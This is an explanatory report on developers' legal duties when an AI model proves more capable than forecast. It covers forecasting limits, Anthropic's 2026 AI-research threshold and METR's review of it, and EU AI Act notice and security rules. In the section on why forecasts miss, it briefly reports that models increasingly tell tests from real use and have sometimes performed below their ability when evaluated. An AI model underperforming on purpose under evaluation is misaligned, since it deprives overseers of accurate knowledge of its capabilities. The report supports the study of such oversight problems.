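# Legal obligations when a trained AI model proves more capable than expected

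## How a trained model can turn out more capable than forecast

Before training a large AI model, companies estimate what it will be able to do and use that estimate to plan its security, testing and release date. Sometimes the finished model can do more than expected, including things that a law or the company's own policy treats as dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. By then, copies of the model may exist in several places, and the work that produced it may have been entirely lawful at the time. The developer's legal obligations from that point depend on some technical facts about how training works and when anyone can know its result.

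### What training produces

An AI model of this kind is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a very large set of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe two main stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

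Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that this includes undoing the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A single training run also produces a series of models, because developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points during training. Developers make more models by fine-tuning or compressing the original, or by distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" until the student has much of the teacher's ability. The law does not always treat these descendants as it treats the original.

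A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or legal duties begin. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the point where a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which tie each one to security and release measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold, and the result depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out all that the model can do through prompts, tools or further training. An unexpected crossing occurs when a developer finds that a model, during or after training, exceeds a threshold the developer had forecast it would stay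 below.

### Why forecasts miss

Informed people can badly misjudge when models will acquire a specific skill. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when language models would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected this only after 2030, but when the researchers ran the comparison, they found that models had already done it. The forecasters' summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, names OpenAI's o3 as one such model. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the virologists. The respondents were outsiders, so the result does not prove that o3 surprised OpenAI.

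A trained model can exceed its forecast partly because developers mostly do not build skills one at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that the many techniques in use largely harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He measures progress in that process by pretraining loss (perplexity is the same quantity in another form), which is lower the better a base model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is fairly predictable, but particular skills are less so. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks on which performance did not follow a regular curve as models improved. Performance got worse on some, fluctuated or showed no trend on others, and jumped on some. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks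 scale reliably.

More hopefully, the same paper finds that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even when nobody could have said in advance what those abilities would be. This should help a developer that is catching up with a rival, because it can look at what the rival's model does, but a developer whose model has a lower loss than any before it has no earlier model to compare it with.

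Trends can also break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to figures that OpenAI had published for its own models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test data set is small. Progress in hacking sped up too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that models complete 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026,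 and two later models beat both trends by a wide margin.

A forecast based on pretraining also leaves out whatever the developer adds afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a capabilities index on which o3 scores 147 and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 22 points equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect more generally. Among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed base-model perplexity rose about half as fast as the frontier of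 such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

As recently as early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported general agreement that fine-tuning mostly modulates a model's general abilities without adding much to them, a view that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's o3. The paper also estimates that giving a model 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power at the time of use can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. Software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps adds ability too, and neither method changes the model's weights.

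Finally, early tests may not elicit everything a model can do. AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task to compare results over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest hacking tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI acknowledges that its capped figures understate what models can do, but a developer that treated such a figure as its model's upper limit would underestimate the model. Seven of the twelve company frameworks include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. Even a determined effort can fall short, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues note that in some experiments models have performed below their ability when evaluated.

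### When the developer finds out

How much the developer can still prevent depends on when it learns that the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it tests checkpoints during training, it can stop the run before the ability grows further and tighten security before the final weights exist. But the checkpoint in which the ability was found has already been saved, and it needs to be protected or deleted. Eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development. OpenAI's requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level, regardless of release plans.

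If a company tests a model after training but before release, the weights already exist, but it can still use the results to prevent theft, risky internal use, and release. Several companies were in roughly this position in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

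A developer may also discover that a model is more capable than forecast once its own staff are using it. The developer can still keep the model from the public, but by then the model will have written code, had access to company systems and perhaps produced training data for other models, and the developer cannot undo that.

What a company can do after release depends largely on how it released the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add filters, cut off users or withdraw the model. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, or stop others from training on outputs they have already collected. A reassuring test result for one version also may not hold for the next. AISI received a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models that developers held back in 2026. In 3 of 10 attempts, that checkpoint completed a simulated network attack that no model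 had finished before.

### Triggers known in advance and triggers found by testing

Lawmakers can avoid some of this uncertainty by attaching duties to training compute, the total number of operations used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows that the arithmetic is simple. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9×10^20 operations. A training run of 8×10^24 operations therefore needs about 42,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 5,000 chips running at that speed for two months. In practice it needs more, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. A developer knows this when it books the chips, so a compute rule can apply before there is a model to test. One such rule is the European Union's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Another was the American Executive Order 14110, which set its reporting threshold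 at 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) records that the government has since rescinded the order.

Training compute tracks danger only loosely. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their paper also cites older estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the compute actually used. If that is right, a model trained with 8×10^24 operations could perform like one trained with between 4×10^25 and 1.6×10^26, while its official compute count would barely change. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, applies this criticism to the laws, which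 largely assume that bigger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced abilities.

A capability threshold tracks the danger much more closely, but nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will cross it. Someone has to test the actual model. The most informative test would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they managed to make and release a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Laboratory exercises with harmless stand-ins are slow and expensive. When the Carnegie Endowment published its paper, most tests were quick sets of questions, deliberately easier than the real task. A poor score is good evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it has crossed, and often means only that the developer can no longer rule out a crossing.

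Policies based on capability thresholds usually take the form of "if-then" commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, the "if" is a model able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy "or even store" the model. Because tests are imprecise, the commitment can include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when the capability looks near. Companies adopt such commitments voluntarily, but regulators can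 also enforce them. They appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can agree on what to do if it does.

The scheme works best when the safeguards are ready before the model gains the ability that requires them. If a model crosses the threshold unexpectedly, the developer finds out when it is already storing the model under security chosen for a weaker one. On a strict reading, the developer has been in breach since the ability first appeared in the weights, which may be months before anyone measured it.

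### The example model

An invented model makes it possible to compare what different rules would demand on the same facts.

| Date | What happens | What the developer believes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training begins, with a planned total of 8×10^24 operations | The model will stay below every capability threshold |
| 1 March | Training ends; copies of the weights now sit in three places under ordinary security | Ordinary security is enough |
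| 15 April | The developer releases a distilled version | The smaller model is safe because the larger one is |
| 1 May | Tests of the full model show an unexpected crossing | The forecast was wrong |

The developer has not released the full model, but it had released the distilled version 16 days before the discovery. Nobody yet knows how much of the dangerous ability the distilled version acquired from the full model. The training run used four fifths of the compute that would trigger the European presumption. For two months, anyone who broke into the least secure of the three storage sites could have taken the weights.

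Five questions show what a given law, order or policy would make of these facts:

1. What starts the duty? It could be the compute count, the forecast, the test result of 1 May or an order from an official.
2. Who decides that the model has crossed the threshold: the developer, an outside evaluator or a public authority?
3. How long does the developer have, and does the clock run from 1 May or from some earlier date on which it should have known?
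4. What must it do? It may have to give notice (a formal report to a public authority), strengthen security at all three sites, place a hold on release, allow only restricted access for vetted users, or do something about the distilled version already in public hands.
5. What happens to earlier conduct? The two months of ordinary storage and the April release were reasonable on what the developer believed at the time, and a rule may excuse them, require the developer to repair their effects, or make it liable for them.

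## Anthropic's AI-research threshold in 2026 and who decides that a line has been crossed

Most duties that could follow an unexpected crossing depend on what the developer knows, so someone has to be able to establish when it knew. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to work out whether it had crossed one of its own capability thresholds. The date of the crossing is still disputed, even though Anthropic had extensive internal measurements and let an outside evaluator study them for eleven weeks.

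### What the threshold measures

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even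 greater acceleration.

In the policy's illustration, a normal year multiplies training compute by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two such years into one, a factor of 81. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress on algorithms in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and estimates on that basis that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. That is weak evidence, but it suggests that staff can feel their work has changed greatly while it is still unclear whether the company has crossed the threshold.

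The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions under it. Once the company has crossed the threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security research and keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development. The policy also requires an outside review of any risk report on such models whose public version is significantly redacted, but only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The company also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of its own determination that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

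### From the August report to the November filing

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's argument for this inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

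Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

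METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" is accurate, but it doesn't show how close to 2 the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also thought that the public report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

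METR's larger study appeared on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but it did not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

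Most of the team concluded that, for well-specified tasks, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had probably roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Because the threshold is exactly 2, these figures cannot establish whether Anthropic had crossed it.

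Much of the rest of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires filing a registration statement, the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October the company warned in the S-1 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared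 to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the S-1 again to say it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed in current models. Both statements can be true because the S-1 determination was about where the company's research was heading, not about Mythos 5.2 alone.

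Including expectation in the rule allowed Anthropic to declare a crossing earlier. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will usually declare late. But expectation doesn't help when the forecast is too low, as it is when a crossing is unexpected.

### Four moments that could start the clock

If a legal duty had begun at first suspicion, Anthropic's would have begun by mid-August, when it privately called a crossing plausible. Acting on suspicion gives the best protection, and Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it tightened safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without confirming that the model needed them. But a legal duty triggered by suspicion would be easy to evade. An authority would have to prove that someone at the company had suspected a crossing, so the company could protect itself by discouraging staff from writing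 down their worries. The rule would burden companies most where researchers speculate freely, and it could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them.

A failed test, meaning a result at or above the threshold, leaves a dated record. But a developer can make failure less likely by choosing easy tests, making little effort to draw out the model's full abilities, or testing rarely. Even an honest developer has a reason to test less, because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% per test and the tests are independent, a company that runs two has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a company that runs twenty has a 64% chance. Tests also become less informative as models improve. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk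 Report* (2026), which means that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to reveal much. And where the result depends on the analysis, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 does, a company could choose an analysis that puts the result below the threshold.

Waiting for a confirmed finding avoids most false alarms and does little to penalize testing. It also comes closest to Anthropic's own 30-day rule. But the developer controls the date of confirmation, because it can order more tests, refer the matter to a committee, or keep describing the result as uncertain. After its declaration, Anthropic was still assessing the underlying data and its implications. Both a careful company and a stalling one would do this, and an outsider without the data would struggle to tell them apart.

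The alternative is constructive knowledge, the legal term for what a competent developer in the same position should have found out. The law can treat this the same as actual knowledge, which removes the incentive not to look. It would also cover oversights, such as an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's automated filters that the company had not noticed earlier and disclosed in August.

Constructive knowledge is much harder to apply to the research threshold. METR had eleven weeks and extraordinary access, and its conclusion on the July models went no further than "plausible", so a court could hardly hold that a competent developer would have known the threshold had been crossed. Hindsight would make the signs look clearer than they were, and most of the evidence against the most careful developers would come from their own documents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company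 with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. If every such disclosure became proof of earlier negligence, companies would disclose less. A law could reduce this problem by specifying when developers must test, for instance before any release, and dating constructive knowledge from the test that a developer skipped. A developer that ran the required tests properly and found nothing would then be safe.

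Different triggers can also carry different duties. Sending a short confidential notice and restricting access to the weights place little burden on a developer, so the law could reasonably require both after a single failed test. A long hold on release is a much heavier burden, so there is a stronger case for imposing it only after someone has confirmed the result, as long as the law limits how long confirmation may take.

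### Telling investors and telling a regulator

The public learned of Anthropic's declaration from a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investor disclosure has some force because a company can be liable to investors it misleads in a registration statement. Anthropic revised the relevant passage twice in 15 days.

Still, an S-1 is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The declaration doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its timing also depended on the share sale, since a company not planning to sell shares to the public would have had no S-1 to amend. A securities regulator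 also cannot order stronger protection for weights or a hold on a model.

A public filing also cannot include the most important evidence if publishing it would help competitors, whereas a confidential notice can. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Investor disclosure is a useful check because officials can compare what a company tells them with what it tells shareholders, but it is a poor substitute for notice.

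### Who should decide

Serious arguments support leaving the decision to developers. They have the data, know how their tests can mislead, and can act the same day. Much of the evidence that METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and an official without Anthropic's staff to explain it would probably have struggled more to interpret it. Anthropic also notes in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants.

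However, a developer that finds its model has crossed the threshold faces delay and extra security requirements, while much of the danger falls on others. The August report shows how much latitude the developer has even without making a false statement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic thinks that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate.

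METR's study is not quite a model for that, since it took place on Anthropic's terms. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in. Anthropic even had the right to veto publication of a different review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it let the review appear without redactions. A public authority would need its own right to see the data and to publish its conclusion.

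The two cases can be partly reconciled by treating the two possible answers differently. If a developer declares that it has crossed a threshold, safeguards can begin without an outside check, because companies have little reason to declare a crossing falsely. Outside confirmation is worth the delay when a test points to a crossing but the developer concludes that it was a false alarm, because that conclusion serves the developer's own interest.

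### The example model under each trigger

Suppose the developer of the example model confirms the 1 May result only on 20 May. Suppose also that an engineer had remarked on 10 April that the model's answers were surprisingly good, and that a competent developer would have tested the full model before releasing anything distilled from it. The table uses the 30-day period from Anthropic's policy, but statutes set their own periods.

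| What starts the clock | Start | End of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | 10 April | 10 May |
| What a competent developer should have found | 15 April at the latest | 15 May |
| Failed test | 1 May | 31 May |
| Confirmed finding | 20 May | 19 June |

If only a confirmed finding counts, the developer may leave the weights in three places under ordinary security for another 19 days after the test. It could restrict access to all three on 1 May and relax the restrictions if the result proved false, but it would not have to. If constructive knowledge counts, the period ends five days before the developer is sure it has anything to report.

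The choice of trigger also changes how the law would view the release of the distilled version on 15 April. If the clock starts at the failed test or the confirmed finding, the developer released that version in ignorance. If it starts at the engineer's remark, the developer already had some reason to suspect the model from which the version was distilled. Under constructive knowledge, the developer released a version that it should have known might be dangerous. If the developer had never run the tests of 1 May, neither the failed-test clock nor the confirmed-finding clock would have started.

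## The European Union's two-week notice

The European Union's AI Act gives companies at most two weeks to tell the European Commission, the Union's executive, about any model in the class that the Act regulates most strictly. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes most large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind any company that makes such a model available in the Union, wherever it is based. On the Commission's current reading, a developer's discovery that its model is more capable than forecast doesn't start the two-week period.

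### Which models the strict rules cover

The Act calls this class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it belongs. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but a model trained with less compute can still qualify on its abilities.

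The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, which makes it hard to reconcile with the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. The Act's standard depends on the best current models, and in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve. A developer could therefore find that its model helps novices make a weapon and still argue that the model is outside the class, because several stronger models already do the same. The Act also does not specify whether one outstanding ability is enough or whether the model has to match the most advanced models overall.

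The law firm DLA Piper describes the standard as deliberately broad and notes that the Commission keeps wide discretion in applying it. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the guidelines offer indicative criteria but no exhaustive method for identifying systemic risk.

### When the two weeks begin

*Article 52* requires a provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for a model) to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it "becomes known" that the model will.

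Both of these moments are easy to date for compute. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble explains that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission asks providers in its guidelines to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they should keep monitoring their actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

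Suppose the developer of the example model had finalized a plan on 1 December for a training run of 1.2×10^25 operations. Its notice would have been due by 15 December, before training began and four and a half months before the tests on 1 May.

The guidelines also set out which compute counts toward the threshold. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. It excludes testing, failed experiments and the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation.

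It is much harder to date when a model became capable enough. Article 52 mentions knowledge only for a requirement that the model *will* meet. Once a model has the relevant abilities, the literal wording starts the two weeks from when it gained them, whether or not anyone has measured them. A developer that learned in May what its model could already do in March would have missed the deadline before it knew there was anything to report. A court might well decide that the two weeks cannot start until the company knows, but it would then have to decide whether knowledge means a suspicion, a failed test, a confirmed finding or what a competent developer should have found out.

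The Commission avoids this problem by reading the duty narrowly. According to two footnotes in the guidelines, only training compute above the presumption threshold or a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities can currently trigger a notice. That will change only if the Commission amends the thresholds or adds benchmarks through a delegated act, a supplementary rule made under powers in the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* also ties notice to compute.

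Recital 112 gives this reading some support, because it refers to requirements "that lead to the presumption". But Article 52 itself refers to the capability condition, not the presumption, and the summary that the Commission's AI Act help desk prints above the article mentions both the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities. Neither the guidelines nor the summary is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, the narrow reading is the better guide to what will happen in practice, because the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will base enforcement on its guidelines.

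In the same guidelines, the Commission takes the view that a model belongs to the class as soon as it meets the capability condition, and that its provider must comply with the relevant obligations from then on. The narrow reading could therefore have the odd result that a developer must meet the heavy duties of security and risk assessment but not the lighter duty of sending a notice.

### Rebuttal and designation

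When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and may use benchmark results, actual or forecast. It cannot rely on safeguards, since a model that is safe only because of its filters is still classed as a systemic-risk model. The provider's duties continue until the Commission informs it that the Commission has accepted its arguments.

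This procedure is the part of the guidelines that deals most directly with a missed forecast. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments and the facts behind them later change substantially, or turn out to have been wrong, the provider must notify again. A developer that had used 1.2×10^25 operations and persuaded the Commission with a forecast of modest scores would therefore have to notify it again when the real scores came in higher. On the Commission's reading, the developer of the example model has no such duty, because it used only 8×10^24 operations and never had to make those arguments.

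The Commission can also place a model in the class by designation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. In its FAQ, the Commission says this power is meant for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

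If a provider fails to send a required notice, the Commission can designate the model, backdate the duties to when the model first met the condition, and fine the provider.

Designation could work well for an unexpected crossing, because the Commission could act on the test result itself, but it first has to learn of the result. It can demand information, and by late 2026 its AI Office, the department that supervises these models, had opened a whistleblower channel. Neither guarantees that an official will hear about a 1 May test by 15 May.

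### What a provider must do once its model is in the class

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

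These duties cover more than the released product. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run and includes the provider's later work on it. The security duty therefore covers stored weights even if the public has never used them. The Act may also apply to models kept inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only for inessential internal processes, but the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release falls outside the Act.

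Unexpectedly crossing a threshold is not itself a serious incident. The Act defines serious incidents by harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the AI Office adds serious security breaches, including the theft of weights. A test that reveals a dangerous ability involves none of these. If someone had already stolen the weights, the theft would be reportable regardless of the test result.

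Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission expects to send them more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, in its October 2026 update, explains that only harmonised technical standards do so, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

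The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, comes closer than Article 52 to a rule for unexpected crossings. A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model in the class on the market, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. A failed capability test would often provide such grounds. The signatory has a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to send it. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the explanation.

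The chapter also bars signatories that find a risk unacceptable from continuing to develop, release or use the model until they have made the risk acceptable. Their options include a hold on release, restrictions, withdrawal and recall. This is the nearest thing in the European rules to an automatic hold. But each signatory defines acceptable risk in advance and makes the first judgement on whether its model meets that definition.

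A signatory must decide which attackers it needs to keep out and protect the model's weights against them until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model is exempt from this security requirement if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

The Code fixes firm dates for incidents. A signatory must send its first report within the following periods after learning that its model was involved:

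| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines depend on what the company knows, which makes them easier to apply than the literal wording of Article 52. They still leave a gap, since a company can't report a theft it has not detected.

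Someone inside the company must also be responsible for acting on a bad result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's requirement that providers allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

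### Recall, fines and the Commission's capacity

The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 93*, on the European Commission's website, calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one can face a fine. The Commission can also ask for mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

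The article allows restriction, withdrawal and recall where "necessary and appropriate" and does not expressly limit them to models in the systemic-risk class. As worded, the Commission could restrict a dangerous model below the compute threshold without first designating it. A provider would probably contest that, and the Act guarantees it procedural rights. Recall is also little help once others have downloaded the weights. Recital 112 notes that early notice matters especially for open-source models because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

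Fines under *Article 101* can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving it incomplete or misleading information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model. In each case it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement protects a developer whose careful forecast turned out to be wrong, but not one whose forecast had no reasonable basis. EU product liability law separately governs compensation for people injured by a model.

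These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is enough to justify a fine. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments and security in response.

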